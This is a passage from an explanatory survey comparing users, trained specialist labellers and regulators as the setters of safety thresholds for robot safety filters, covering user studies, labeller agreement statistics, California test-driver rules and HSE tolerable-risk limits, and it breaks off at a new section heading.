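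People near the robot may also know things about the place that the developer does not. *Correcting learned robot policies with human feedback* (Pek, 2022) describes a simulated coffee-delivery robot that kept getting stuck on carpets. A non-expert suggested that it should never drive onto a carpet, and a safety filter built on that advice prevented the failure every time. Pek adds that bad advice can produce a fix that does not work elsewhere.

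### Showing the robot where danger begins

Users can demonstrate their limits, even though few could state them as distances and angles. *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents SECURE, a method built around this idea.

1. The user guides the robot arm through the task by hand. SECURE treats every state in these demonstrations as safe.
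2. The user shows states that are close to dangerous. With the robot standing still and holding a cup of coffee, for example, she moves her own arm to where the cup feels too close. Nobody has to demonstrate an actual collision.
3. A neural network learns a safety score that is positive for the safe states and negative for the near-dangerous ones.
4. While the robot works, the shield draws a batch of possible actions from the robot's controller and keeps those that pass a safety test.
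5. The robot carries out the average of the actions that passed or, if that average fails the test, the passing action closest to it. If too few actions pass, the shield searches more widely.

The test in step 4 looks at how fast the score is falling as well as whether it is positive:

(next score − current score) / time step + α(current score) ≥ 0,

where α is a function that is zero at zero and rises with the score. If the time step is 1 and α is half the current score, each score must be at least half the one before. A robot with a score of 10 may drop to 5 in one step, but a robot with a score of 2 may drop only to 1. The robot therefore has to slow down as it nears the boundary. If the shield checked only for a positive score, a fast robot could get so close that it could no longer stop in time. Engineers call a score with these properties a control barrier function.

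With this method, the user who gives the labels in effect sets the threshold too. The cut-off is always zero, but she moves the boundary by holding her arm closer or farther away. Yang and colleagues accept a large distance as "near-dangerous" even when the expected harm is small.

They first checked the method on a simulated robot for which a formula gives the correct safety function. After training on 1,600 states labelled by the formula, the network accepted 4.1% of unsafe states and rejected 1.9% of safe ones. They also report strong performance in two other simulations when up to half the labels were wrong. This result is hard to interpret, because yes-or-no labels carry no information about safety if half of them are flipped at random.

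The first test on a real robot was a kitchen task in which a robotic arm cut tofu with a knife near a person. The roboticists gave the demonstrations themselves because of the danger. Yang and colleagues recorded five cuts and replayed each one twice, once with a human arm nearby but out of the way and once with the human arm in the robot's path. In the second case, they paused the robot until the person's arm had moved. A camera above the table located the person's wrist and elbow, and the software drew a cylinder around the forearm as the region to avoid.

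In ten test episodes, SECURE finished the cut nine times and never hit the arm. Two methods that imitate demonstrations without a shield finished seven and eight times, but all their episodes were dangerous. The difference is large, but with only ten episodes, SECURE's true collision rate could still be as high as about 26%. The test also doesn't show whether ordinary users can teach a robot to be safe, since experts supplied the labels.

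The second test did involve users. Twelve people, ten of them men, each taught a robot to put down a cup of coffee while they fetched a book from beside it. Each participant guided the arm through the task five times. The researchers then replayed the movements and paused at four points for the participant to show safe and unsafe arm positions and cup angles. This took less than an hour per person.

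In a second session, each participant worked beside the robot for twelve episodes, three under each of four conditions. The robot's controller and its safety function had each learned from either that participant's own data or everyone's, which gave the four conditions. Participants rated the robot after every episode.

| Controller learned from | Safety function learned from | Task (out of 105) | Safety (out of 42) | Perceived safety (out of 42) |
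|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own data | Own data | 73.3 | 31.3 | 33.2 |
| Own data | Everyone's data | 77.1 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| Everyone's data | Own data | 81.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| Everyone's data | Everyone's data | 73.6 | 35.3 | 35.8 |

The combination of a shared controller and a personal safety function scored highest on all three scales, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this may show the value of personal training. One participant said the personal function matched "exactly how I defined my comfort zone", while another felt that the shared one aimed the cup at their face. But when the controller was also trained on the participant's own data, the personal safety function scored lower than the shared one. Averaged over both controllers, the shared function scored about one point higher on each safety scale. None of these differences was statistically significant, and Yang and colleagues draw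 no conclusion about which function is better. The study shows that lay users can teach a robot to behave in a way they rate as fairly safe, but not that they are better off with their own safety function than with one learned from a group.

A personal function is also hard to calibrate, because a low stated miss rate needs many independent examples to support it. SECURE trained on 2,500 near-dangerous states per participant, but these came from at most 20 pauses. States from the same pause are nearly alike, so they count for far fewer than 2,500 independent examples.

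### Rating the robot's behaviour

Users can also judge the robot's behaviour and leave the shield's setting to a program. *Human-Feedback Shield Synthesis for Perceived Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marta, Pek and colleagues, 2022) argues that formally verified shields usually restrict a robot too much, because they are designed as if everything around the robot were trying to cause an accident. The paper aims instead for perceived safety, with a shield whose caution people can adjust through feedback. For a mobile robot among people, the setting is the minimum distance it must keep from them.

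Training alternates between two loops. In the inner loop, the robot learns its task under the current shield. In the outer loop, people see examples of the resulting behaviour and rate them on a scale from "very unsafe" through "fine" to "very safe". Pek, a co-author, explains that a rating of "fine" supports the current setting, while ratings towards either end of the scale support a setting further from the current one. The program averages the settings that the ratings support and combines the result with its earlier estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more certain.

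Suppose the current estimate is 1.0 metre with a variance of 0.04, and four samples based on the ratings, each with a variance of 0.16, average 1.4 metres. The old estimate and the four samples together have equal weight (1/0.04 = 4/0.16 = 25), so the new estimate is halfway between them, at 1.2 metres. The robot trains again with the new distance, and the cycle repeats until the estimate hardly changes.

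Marta and colleagues ran two user studies with the mobile robot. They report that the method settled on behaviour that people perceived as safe, and that it could collect feedback on several versions of the robot's behaviour at once. They also found that it tolerates noisy feedback. Pek's example of this uses simulated raters and a moon-landing game in which "safe" meant not overusing the main engine. The setting still converged when half the feedback was random, but it took longer. The user studies show that people can steer a robot towards behaviour that feels safe to them, but ratings cannot establish whether the robot also became less likely to hit anyone.

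Raters can also misread the scale. In the moon-landing example, a rating of "very safe" loosens the shield because the program treats it as evidence that the limit is stricter than necessary, so a rater who means it as praise makes the robot less cautious. Because ratings are averaged, if nine people answer "fine" and one answers "very unsafe", the combined value moves only a tenth as far as that person's rating alone would have moved it.

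### Changing the rule while the robot works

With SECURE and the method of Marta and colleagues, the robot has to learn again when a user changes her mind. With *AnySafe*, she only has to supply a new picture. The filter is trained to avoid scenes drawn at random from its stored images, which prepares it for many possible rules. Another network learns to compare scenes by the features that matter for safety, such as the position of an object. When the user supplies a picture, the filter estimates how close the robot would come to that scene even while doing its best to avoid it, and intervenes if the robot would come too close.

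The researchers used a simulated car and three sets of labelled image pairs to test how the calibration labels change what counts as too close. Two images counted as showing the same failure if the car's positions were within 0.3 metres of each other in the first set, 0.4 metres in the second and 0.5 metres in the third. The filter stayed the same, and only the threshold changed.

| Positions labelled as the same failure | Average closest approach | Runs that stayed out of the forbidden area |
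|---|---|---|
| Within 0.3 m | 0.38 m | 90.8% |
| Within 0.4 m | 0.48 m | 88.0% |
| Within 0.5 m | 0.57 m | 92.4% |

The car kept a greater distance when the labels followed a stricter criterion, so one filter can serve people with different standards without retraining. But on average about one run in ten still entered the forbidden area, although every run began from a position where the car could have avoided it. The labels came from a distance formula rather than from people. Three real people would not differ only in the distance they wanted, since one might care about speed and another about which way the car was facing.

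In a test with a real robot arm sweeping small objects across a table, the filter also detected a forbidden region between two regions for which the researchers had trained separate fixed filters. None of the fixed filters detected it. However, *AnySafe* assumes that the picture shows something that was in its world model's training data. A parent who shows the robot a picture of a toddler beside the table can't rely on the filter if the training images contained no toddlers.

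### Feeling safer without being safer

All three methods depend on what people perceive as dangerous, which can change even when the actual danger does not. In *Safe Spot*, Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues (2024) had 21 people each walk past a four-legged robot 32 times. In half the encounters the robot looked "dominant", trotting on straight legs with its arm raised. In the other half it looked "submissive", crawling on bent legs with its arm pulled in. Its maximum speed (0.5 metres per second) and its instructions for keeping clear of obstacles were the same in both cases.

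On a five-point scale, participants rated the submissive robot's safety 3.5 on average and the dominant robot's 3.2. Hashimoto and colleagues found no evidence that posture changed how close people and robot came when they met head-on. The two versions may still have differed somewhat in physical risk, since one participant worried about hitting the taller robot with a swinging arm. But many comments were about the robot's character. People called the dominant robot intimidating, rude or arrogant, and one disliked that it seemed to look them in the eye, although its "head" was really its hand. Another participant instead found the submissive robot threatening, because its crouch looked like that of an animal about to pounce.

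If ratings like these adjusted a shield, a manufacturer could get a shorter minimum distance approved by making the robot crouch. Surroundings also affect ratings. When the 25 human respondents in *Robots in the City* compared pictures of the same street with and without a delivery robot, they judged the street with the robot safer in 51% of daytime comparisons and 68% of night-time ones. Some felt that a robot made a dark street safer, which has little to do with whether the robot might run into them.

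The evidence that people relax with experience is also mixed. In the study by Hashimoto and colleagues, participants who had already met the robot in person rated it slightly less safe than those who knew it only from photos and videos (3.3 against 3.5). Some said that a stumble or a sudden change of direction had made them more wary. Prabhakar and Billard were thinking of longer use, so this does not refute them, but it suggests that a personal setting should be as easy to tighten as to loosen.

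### People who never gave a label

People near the same robot can judge its safety differently depending on their role. In the casualty-transport study by Pandey and colleagues, riders rated the robot's general safety lower than bystanders did, but they seemed to tolerate its approach at closer range, perhaps because they expected it to come and fetch them. The evidence for this tolerance is a safety index between 0 and 1, which the researchers calculated from the robot's distance and speed and raised to a power ρ fitted to each person's ratings. A low ρ means that the person feels safe even when the robot is close. The average was 0.29 for riders and 0.97 for bystanders. For a slow robot about two metres away, the index is 0.5 before the adjustment and becomes about 0.82 for a typical rider and 0.51 for a typical bystander. A designer who wanted to protect the more sensitive group would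 have to decide whether to rely on the general safety ratings or on ρ.

Their results on repeated exposure conflict in the same way. Between the first and second trial in each driving mode, riders' average safety rating rose from 3.58 to 4.11 out of 5, while the fitted index fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Pandey and colleagues conclude from the index that riders came to feel less safe, but the riders' own ratings suggest the opposite.

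The study's fitted scores fell into four clusters for riders and five for bystanders, with one outlier in each group. If that holds more widely, a robot could offer personal settings as a handful of presets, and users would not have to spend an hour teaching it.

Even with presets, some people near the robot would have no part in choosing the setting. Suppose a man who lives alone teaches his robot that it may carry hot coffee within 20 centimetres of his arm. When his granddaughter visits, her face is level with the cup. His labels contain no information about a child's face, and he has accepted a risk on her behalf. The principle that those who bear the risk should decide counts against his setting, just as it counted against the developer's. In a hospital, a sedated patient cannot label anything, so a nurse or relative would have to choose for them. The studies of personal settings provide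 little evidence about such cases. Yang and colleagues' participants were adults who had taught the robot themselves, and most were under 36.

The robot could apply the strictest setting of anyone nearby and a cautious default for strangers. But it would have to notice and identify every person, and a mistake in either could return it to the looser setting.

### Personal settings inside a fixed limit

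A simpler safeguard is to let users tighten a fixed outer limit but never loosen it. If the outer limit requires a distance of 0.5 metres, a user who asks for 0.8 gets 0.8, and a user who asks for 0.3 still gets 0.5. With learned safety functions, an action would go ahead only if it passed both the outer filter and the personal one. Prabhakar and Billard suggest something close to this when they write that personal filters could work together with existing ones.

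This gives the granddaughter the same protection as the outer limit, whatever her grandfather prefers. When the personal filter blocks an action, the outer filter must also check the replacement, or the robot might swerve away from its owner and into a visitor. Tightening the personal limit can also leave the robot unable to pass someone. In Hashimoto and colleagues' test corridor, which was 1.2 metres wide, a robot that had to stay a full metre from one person would have to stop and might block the way for everyone else.

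Accepting this safeguard also means giving up part of the case for personal settings. A user who grows more comfortable with her robot can relax her setting only as far as the outer limit, so someone else still decides the most risk she may accept. That could be the developer, or a regulator who sets legal limits on force and contact.

SECURE uses a related idea. The states that a user marks as near-dangerous should surround the truly dangerous ones, so that the robot cannot reach a collision without first crossing the user's boundary. If they do, the personal rule is always stricter than the physical one. But the user draws this boundary herself, and no separate limit protects her if she leaves a gap. Yang and colleagues therefore describe SECURE's safety as an empirical finding, not a guarantee.

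No study appears to have tested personal settings inside a fixed outer limit. Pandey and colleagues calculated each participant's ρ only after the trials, so nobody experienced a robot with a personal setting. *Influence of robot motion and human factors on users' perceived safety* examines a rule that ties a robot's speed to its distance from a person, which is meant to avoid startling people. The study had 15 participants under the rule and 29 without it, but the rule had no personal settings. In *Safety with Agency*, 83 people drove in a racing simulator with a filter that corrected their steering and braking, which tests a limit on users' actions rather than on the thresholds they choose. A direct test would let users ask for settings on both sides of the outer limit, then bring in a second person who had labelled nothing. Researchers could count how often the robot broke the outer limit,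 how much work it still did, and how many users tried to switch the filter off.

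## The view that trained specialists should do the labelling

People who live or work beside a robot know how much an injury or a fright would matter to them, but they may not foresee one. A safety label has to mark danger before harm happens, so the labeller must predict where the robot will be a moment later.

Suppose a delivery robot slows by 1 metre per second every second when it brakes. At 1.5 metres per second it needs about 1.1 metres to stop, and at 3 metres per second it needs 4.5. If a child steps out 2 metres ahead, the robot stops in time at the lower speed but hits her at the higher one. An onlooker who judges by the 2-metre gap would label both cases the same. A robot arm can mislead onlookers in a similar way if its elbow swings outwards whenever the gripper turns, because most people watch the gripper.

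Some members of the public notice this difficulty themselves. In *Robots in the City*, one woman in her thirties said she worried about collisions because she could not easily predict where the humanoid and the delivery robot would move.

On this view, the labels should come from people who have learned to predict what the robot will do, though someone else may choose the threshold. Saunders and Sastry didn't need this training to oversee the Atari games because they had picked catastrophes that were easy to recognise.

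### Labelling difficult driving scenes

The most direct evidence comes from self-driving cars. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents FluidTest, a procedure for finding dangerous plans made by driving software. A labeller sees camera images of a road with two paths drawn on them, one from an expert driver and one from the software, and decides whether the software's path adds any danger that the expert's path does not have. The labeller can answer "yes", "no" or "not sure", and a plausible future risk counts as a danger even if no collision follows.

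Sun and colleagues selected 151 difficult scenes from a public dataset by the self-driving company Waymo. Five people labelled the paths that one driving program planned for these scenes. Three were researchers on the project, and they agreed with one another more than the two outsiders did. The outsiders struggled to tell from lines on a picture how the car would move, so they found it harder to anticipate threats.

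Among the researchers, the overlap rate was 79.31% and Fleiss' kappa was 0.7145. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

The two figures are consistent if "overlap" means that all three researchers gave the same answer. In the other 20.69% of scenes, one of the three possible pairs must still have agreed, since only "yes" and "no" counted. The average agreement between pairs is therefore 79.31% + 20.69%/3, or about 86%. If roughly 60% of the answers were of one kind and 40% of the other, chance alone would produce agreement of about 52%. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.71.

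Kappa matters most when danger is rare. Suppose two people label 1,000 actions and each marks 20 as unsafe, with only 5 in common. They agree on 97% of the actions, yet kappa is only about 0.23. A developer who reported the 97% alone would hide that the labellers mostly disagree about which actions are dangerous.

The researchers agreed partly because of training. Only one of them knew the full list of 32 threats and the reasoning behind the labels. The other two researchers' labels were at first almost as noisy as the outsiders', especially in ambiguous scenes that called for a worst-case judgement. Sun and colleagues then added more examples to the guidance to show how to compare the two paths, when a plausible future risk counts as a threat and when to answer "not sure". Disagreement between the researchers then fell substantially.

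Sun and colleagues conclude that this kind of labelling can be taught, and that labellers need well-chosen examples rather than knowledge of how the software works. They had no time to train the two outsiders, so they treat the outsiders' lower consistency as a limitation of the study rather than proof that outsiders cannot do the job. The study therefore supports training labellers more than hiring people with a particular background.

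The sample is only three trained labellers from one project. Their agreement also doesn't show that they were right. If all three wrongly believed that cyclists always keep a straight line, they would make the same mistakes and kappa would stay high.

Labellers also learned from the examples how cautious to be. Some disagreements came from missed details, such as a path that drifted onto a double yellow line, which a labeller could overlook without the magnifier. Others came from different readings of the scene, as when some labellers took a wide road for a one-way street. But drivers also differ in how cautious they are, and an example that shows when a plausible risk counts as a threat gives labellers a common standard to follow. Whoever writes the examples therefore helps decide how strict the robot will be, even before anyone sets a threshold.

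The wording of the question matters as well as the labeller's skill. Waymo's dataset contained human ratings, which a formula uses to score each planned path. Sun and colleagues found added threats in 40% of the paths with the highest scores. In one scene, the software failed to give way to a cyclist but scored 10 out of 10, because the human-rated path used for comparison did not give way either. The expert driver had given way, so comparing the software's path with the expert's revealed the danger.

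Consistent labels are also easier for a model to learn. Sun and colleagues trained two models to predict the labels, and each was about 72% accurate. After they removed the scenes on which the three researchers disagreed, accuracy rose to 93% for one model and 100% for the other. The test set was tiny, since 13 correct answers out of 14 would give 93%, and a robot on the road would still have to handle the ambiguous scenes.

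### Dangers that untrained people can recognise

Untrained people did fairly well at correcting a robot's failures in *Correct Me If I'm Wrong*, a study by van Waveren, Pek and colleagues (2022). The 28 participants, recruited online, had little or no programming experience, and most had never interacted with a robot. Each saw three failures of a simulated kitchen robot, with a picture of the kitchen and a description of the problem. They explained in their own words why the robot had failed and proposed a rule to prevent the same failure. Two of the researchers judged the answers.

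| Task | What went wrong | Understood the failure | Proposed a correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | There were whole tomatoes but no slices | 79% | 71% |
| Cake | There was almond flour but no wheat flour | 71% | 61% |
| Coffee | The robot got stuck on a carpet | 82% | 61% |

On average, 77% of participants understood a given failure. Seventeen participants understood all three failures and two understood none. The paper gives 67% as the average for correct rules, although the three figures in the table average 64%.

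Van Waveren and colleagues turned some of the answers into shields that changed or blocked the robot's actions, then retrained the robot with them. With a correct rule, the robot learned the salad task about 30% faster than without a shield. One wrong answer sent the robot to fetch a plate and then a tomato slice, but there were still no slices, so the shield kept triggering itself. A wrong answer to the coffee problem gave a fixed series of moves around the carpet. The robot learned fastest and earned a higher reward with this rule, so a developer who looked only at the training results would have preferred it, but the moves worked only in that one kitchen.

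These results do not refute the case for specialists, because the participants had an easier task. The robot had already reported each failure, so they had to explain a failure rather than predict one. The causes were also common kitchen problems, and none could injure anyone. Van Waveren and colleagues expect non-experts to struggle to correct an arm's detailed movements unless someone breaks the movement into steps such as "move gripper to bread" and "close gripper".

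Better presentation can replace some expertise. In an earlier round with 18 other people, the carpet failure was hard to understand from a still picture, so the researchers added an animation of the robot getting stuck. An animation of where the car would go might also have helped the outsiders in FluidTest, who had trouble imagining motion from drawn lines.

Untrained people can also judge a robot's progress. In *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023), online workers compared two situations and chose the one closer to the robot's goal. Their answers helped a wheeled robot learn to cross a living room (453 answers from 40 people) and an arm learn to push a bowl (200 answers from 22 people). Both robots also had about ten demonstrations to start from. But a situation can be close to the goal and still be dangerous,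 and Balsells and colleagues warn that a robot exploring in this way could cause a catastrophe.

Written safety rules are much harder to judge. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people sets of rules in a formal language that engineers use to specify a robot's behaviour over time. Participants had to decide whether the rules would keep a simulated player out of harm and let it complete a game of capture the flag. On average they were right 45% of the time. Familiarity with such languages and level of education both made a significant difference. Participants also leaned towards approving the rules, which made them better at recognising good rules but worse at catching bad ones, and a labeller with the same bias would let dangerous actions through.

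Tests of AI models suggest which hazards would best separate a skilled labeller from an unskilled one. *WAtcher* (2026) reports on ten models that judged a robot's planned actions without training for the task. Seven did well when the robot's commands made the collision obvious, but seven missed every case in which a mug would hit the rack it was meant to hang on. In another set of questions, a robot made the same cut with a knife while a person's hand was either in the way or clear of it. Eight models caught every dangerous cut, but seven of the ten also flagged at least 86% of the safe ones, so those seven were reacting to the knife and not to the position of the hand. People may not make the same mistakes, but pairs of scenes like these would show whether a labeller is predicting contact or just reacting to an object that looks dangerous.

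Training therefore seems to matter most when the label depends on motion or contact that has not happened yet, and least when the failure has already occurred and anyone who knows the room can explain it. A company could have specialists label a robot arm's path and ask the household which rooms, objects and surfaces cause trouble.

### An expert in one thing only

Even a good specialist is not reliable about everything. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) point out that the reliability of a judgement depends on who gives it and which part of the task it concerns. A nurse may be good at judging whether a robot is pulling too hard on a patient's shoulder but poor at judging whether its wheels will slip on a wet floor, while the reverse may be true of a robotics engineer.

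They express this with a standard model of how people choose between two runs of a robot. If one run is better by an amount d, the probability that the teacher picks it is

1 / (1 + exp(−β × d)),

where β measures the teacher's reliability. When β is 0, the teacher is guessing. If d is 2, a teacher with β = 1 picks the better run 88% of the time, and one with β = 0.1 picks it only 55% of the time. Training methods usually give every teacher the same β for every question. Daniels-Koch and Freedman let β vary with both the teacher and the pair of runs.

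They tested the effect on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a figure walk. Four artificial teachers each had its own area of expertise. When the program chose a teacher at random for each question, it earned an average reward of 396 on the pole task and 259 on the walking task. When it always chose the teacher with the most expertise on the question, it earned 756 and 890. Each average comes from only five runs, and the walking task is the stronger evidence because the pole results varied so much.

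Choosing the right teacher was not always enough, because some questions fell outside every teacher's expertise. Asking each teacher to compare only similar runs makes such questions rarer. This raised the walking reward to 950 but lowered the pole reward to 580, perhaps because the program learns little from runs that are too alike.

The program could choose so well only because the researchers had written each teacher's expertise as a formula. For real people, β is unknown. Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest estimating it from how much a person's answers vary across similar questions. That would identify a labeller who is guessing, but not one who makes the same mistake every time. Methods that combine raters' labels and give experts more weight have the same problem.

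### Specialists with different standards

Specialists may also disagree because they want different things. The clearest evidence is about chatbots rather than robots. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity of possible harm, empathy, and how clearly the chatbot stated its limits. They had first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings.

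The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the replies. The correlations for the eight factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and by a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.40 is poor. Disagreement was lowest on replies about attention deficit disorder, high on replies that might support suicide or self-harm, and slightly higher on replies that might reinforce hallucinations.

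The psychiatrists differed systematically. The first prioritised avoiding direct harm and gave the highest scores overall. The second cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. The third stressed the user's culture and circumstances and was the strictest. On the factor about stating limits, the third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2. In interviews, this psychiatrist explained that a reply deserved a high score only if the chatbot reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. The first psychiatrist was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy.

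Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would fix this, because an expert would have to give up a defensible professional view. They also warn that long discussions might produce conformity instead of independent judgement. For the factor about limits, however, someone could decide whether a chatbot must always say that it is an AI, and the psychiatrists could then apply that rule consistently even if they disagreed with it. The examples in FluidTest worked in much the same way. Specialists can apply a standard consistently once somebody has chosen it, but their expertise does not determine which standard to choose.

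The study has only three raters, all trained in the United States. Each rated every reply once, so we don't know how often a rater would give the same reply a different rating the second time. The case for specialists is stronger for robots than for chatbots, because an engineer can often run a robot's action in a simulator and see whether it hits anyone, whereas a psychiatrist cannot tell from a single reply whether the user later got better.

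A simulator cannot check every safety label. When a care robot helps a patient to stand, an engineer might label a wobble unsafe because the patient could fall, while a physiotherapist might label it safe because the patient needs to practise balancing. A simulator can estimate how likely a fall is, but not how much risk the exercise is worth.

### What a qualification could require

There appears to be no published qualification for people who label robot safety data, although a standards body or occupational register may have one that researchers do not cite. Research teams set their own requirements, which vary widely.

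Four undergraduates labelled the 500 road scenes in *BD-HazardVLM* (2026), a test of whether AI models notice driving hazards in Bangladesh. One student labelled each scene, and two of the four then reviewed all 500. The team could not report how much the labellers agreed because the scenes had no independent second labels. For *SAFARI* (2026), a collection of hazard analyses for cars, certified safety engineers first practised on the definitions and difficult cases. Two engineers then reviewed each item and agreed about 90% of the time, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

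*RoboGaze* (2026) comes closest to setting a qualification for robot labellers, though its labellers judged computer-generated videos of robots, not actions for a safety filter. The seven labellers had studied robotics, computer vision or mechanical engineering. They took four hours of training and labelled 30 practice clips. The three who became senior labellers had reached a kappa above 0.78 on these clips.

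A qualification for safety instructors would have to cover the robot itself, including how fast it can stop, how its joints move and what its sensors miss. It would also have to cover the setting where the robot works, including how to recognise a drip line in a hospital or how hot oil behaves in a kitchen.

Knowledge of the people at risk is easier to overlook. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues, 2025) discusses robot arms that people with severe motor disabilities control by looking at objects. Fatigue, drooping eyelids and some neurological conditions make eye tracking less accurate, so the arm can select the wrong object. Yet most studies of such controls recruit people without disabilities. An engineer who had only seen those studies might label a movement towards a hot cup as safe, assuming that the user meant to choose it. People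 who use such an arm are specialists in this part of the labelling task, even if they know little about robotics.

Candidates could then take a test on cases with known answers. *SafeTutors* (2026), a paper on the safety of AI tutors, required labellers to match at least 80% of the correct answers in a practice round of 15 or 30 items. For a robot, a simulator could supply the correct answers about collisions, but those about perceived safety would have to come from the people concerned.

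A single pass mark is a weak test of a safety labeller. If 6 of 30 clips are dangerous, a candidate who labels every clip safe scores 80% and passes. The test should therefore give separate marks for missed dangers, for false alarms and for each kind of hazard, since a labeller may be good at spotting collisions but poor at spotting spills. It should also have more than 30 items, because a candidate who would get only 70% right in the long run has about a 16% chance of reaching 80% on a test of that length.

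Labellers would also need to be rechecked over time, because robots get new software and people's standards drift. In *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a project on signs of crisis in mental-health text, new labellers had to pass qualification checks, and the team collected difficult cases for continuing education. A robotics company could do the same and also mix old clips in with new ones to see whether labellers still give the same answers.

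Training can also have unwanted effects. *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (2025) cites research in which crash rates rose after new drivers learned to recover from skids, possibly because the training made them feel safer and take more risks. Labelling differs from driving, but a labeller who has learned how well a robot brakes might also start to trust it too much. Showing labellers clips in which the brakes fail or the floor is wet would help test for this.

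### California's rules for test drivers

California's rules for people who supervise self-driving cars are the nearest existing model for specialist safety labelling. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles announced the current version on 28 April 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A test driver sits in the driver's seat, monitors the car and the road, and must be able to take control immediately. Deciding when to take over requires much the same judgement as deciding when to stop a robot's run and label it unsafe.

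California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires each test driver to hold a state permit. The manufacturer must certify that the driver has held a valid licence for the past three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault accident that injured or killed someone. The driver must also have no conviction for driving under the influence in the past ten years. Drivers must meet these conditions for as long as they hold the permit, and the manufacturer must immediately remove anyone who no longer does.

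Test drivers must also complete the manufacturer's training programme, which has three compulsory parts:

- An experienced driver teaches them behind the wheel what the automated system can and cannot do.
- They learn defensive driving, with practice in recovering from hazardous situations.
- The instruction matches their experience with the system to how mature the technology is.

The manufacturer sends the DMV an outline of the course and reports any important change within 10 business days. The rules for test drivers don't require a minimum number of hours or an examination.

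The rules are more specific about people who work remotely. A remote driver steers or brakes the car from elsewhere, while a remote assistant advises it when it cannot handle a situation. Both must complete training and assessment on the automated system, the tools they use and the procedure for passing problems on. The manufacturer certifies them for particular types of task or request, may assign them only those, and keeps a list of who holds which certificate.

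Certifying labellers by task suits the problem that Daniels-Koch and Freedman describe. A robotics company could certify one person to label arm movements near a patient and another to label driving in corridors, then send each clip to someone with the right certificate. The company would not need to estimate anyone's β from their answers, but it would still need a good test for each certificate.

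These training rules do not cover people who label recorded drives, even though their labels may have a lasting effect on how a whole fleet behaves. Under the rules, the manufacturer writes the course, certifies that drivers meet the conditions and employs or contracts them. If robotics companies trained their safety instructors in the same way, the instructors would use their own company's examples to learn when a risk is serious enough to count.

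## The view that public standards and regulators should set the limit

If a company trains its own safety instructors and also sets the threshold, nobody outside it has a say in how much danger its robots may pose to other people. Supporters of public limits want a regulator or standards body to set that limit for all companies.

Their case starts with bystanders. Someone who buys a delivery robot can weigh its risks against the work it does, but a pedestrian it passes gets nothing from it, never agreed to the risk and may have no other way to walk home. Primatech's *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria* (2012), a consultancy's paper on industrial hazards, calls some extra caution appropriate in limits for the public because people do not choose the risk.

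Makers also gain from a lax threshold, since they lose sales over false alarms while strangers suffer most of the harm from misses. Competition makes this worse, because a careful company whose robots stop often will lose orders to a rival whose robots seldom stop, unless both have to meet the same limit.

Other dangerous machines are already regulated this way. Regulators decide how well car brakes must work and how much radiation may reach the neighbours of a nuclear power station, rather than leaving those decisions to the car makers and plant operators. Industrial robots that touch people also have published limits on how hard they may press.

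These are good arguments for an outside limit on harm, but they do not show that a regulator could set the threshold on a learned safety score directly. A risk score of 0.5 in the work of Vanc and colleagues has no equivalent in the work of Feldman and colleagues, where the score is a distance, and retraining can change what any score means. A public body would have to limit the harm itself, and someone would then have to work out the corresponding score threshold for each robot.

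### Tolerable risk

The idea that a regulator should publish a tolerable level of risk came from the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In his 1986 report on the inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, publish guidelines on tolerable risks to workers and the public, and said that public opinion should underlie the evaluation. HSE noted in its response that this use of "tolerable" was new. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit and trust that someone is keeping it under control, though they may still want it to be smaller.

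According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, its 1992 document on nuclear power divided risks into three regions. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the scheme to other industries in 2001 and attached these figures to it:

| Yearly risk of death for one person | How HSE regards it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable except in unusual circumstances |
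| Between that limit and 1 in 1,000,000 | Tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable |

In the middle region, an organisation that meets the upper limit must also take further precautions unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk they remove. In the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, for example, a separate safety network cut the miss rate from 5% to 1% while the filter blocked about the same share of safe actions. Even if a 5% miss rate met the limit, a developer under this duty would have to adopt the separate network or show that its cost was grossly disproportionate.

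HSE offers its figures as guidelines, based on a judgement about what people will tolerate and not on a calculation. It consulted on that judgement but received only a little over 150 responses, many of them joint replies from interested parties, which was a narrower response than Layfield had hoped for.

In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues note that industry uses the figures widely and, as the title indicates, are critical of the results. One easy mistake is to apply the whole limit to each hazard separately. If a robot has ten separate hazards, and each is allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing a person, that person's total risk could be 1 in 1,000 per year. The figures also cover only death, so a regulator of home robots would need other limits for burns and broken bones.

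### From a yearly limit to a miss rate

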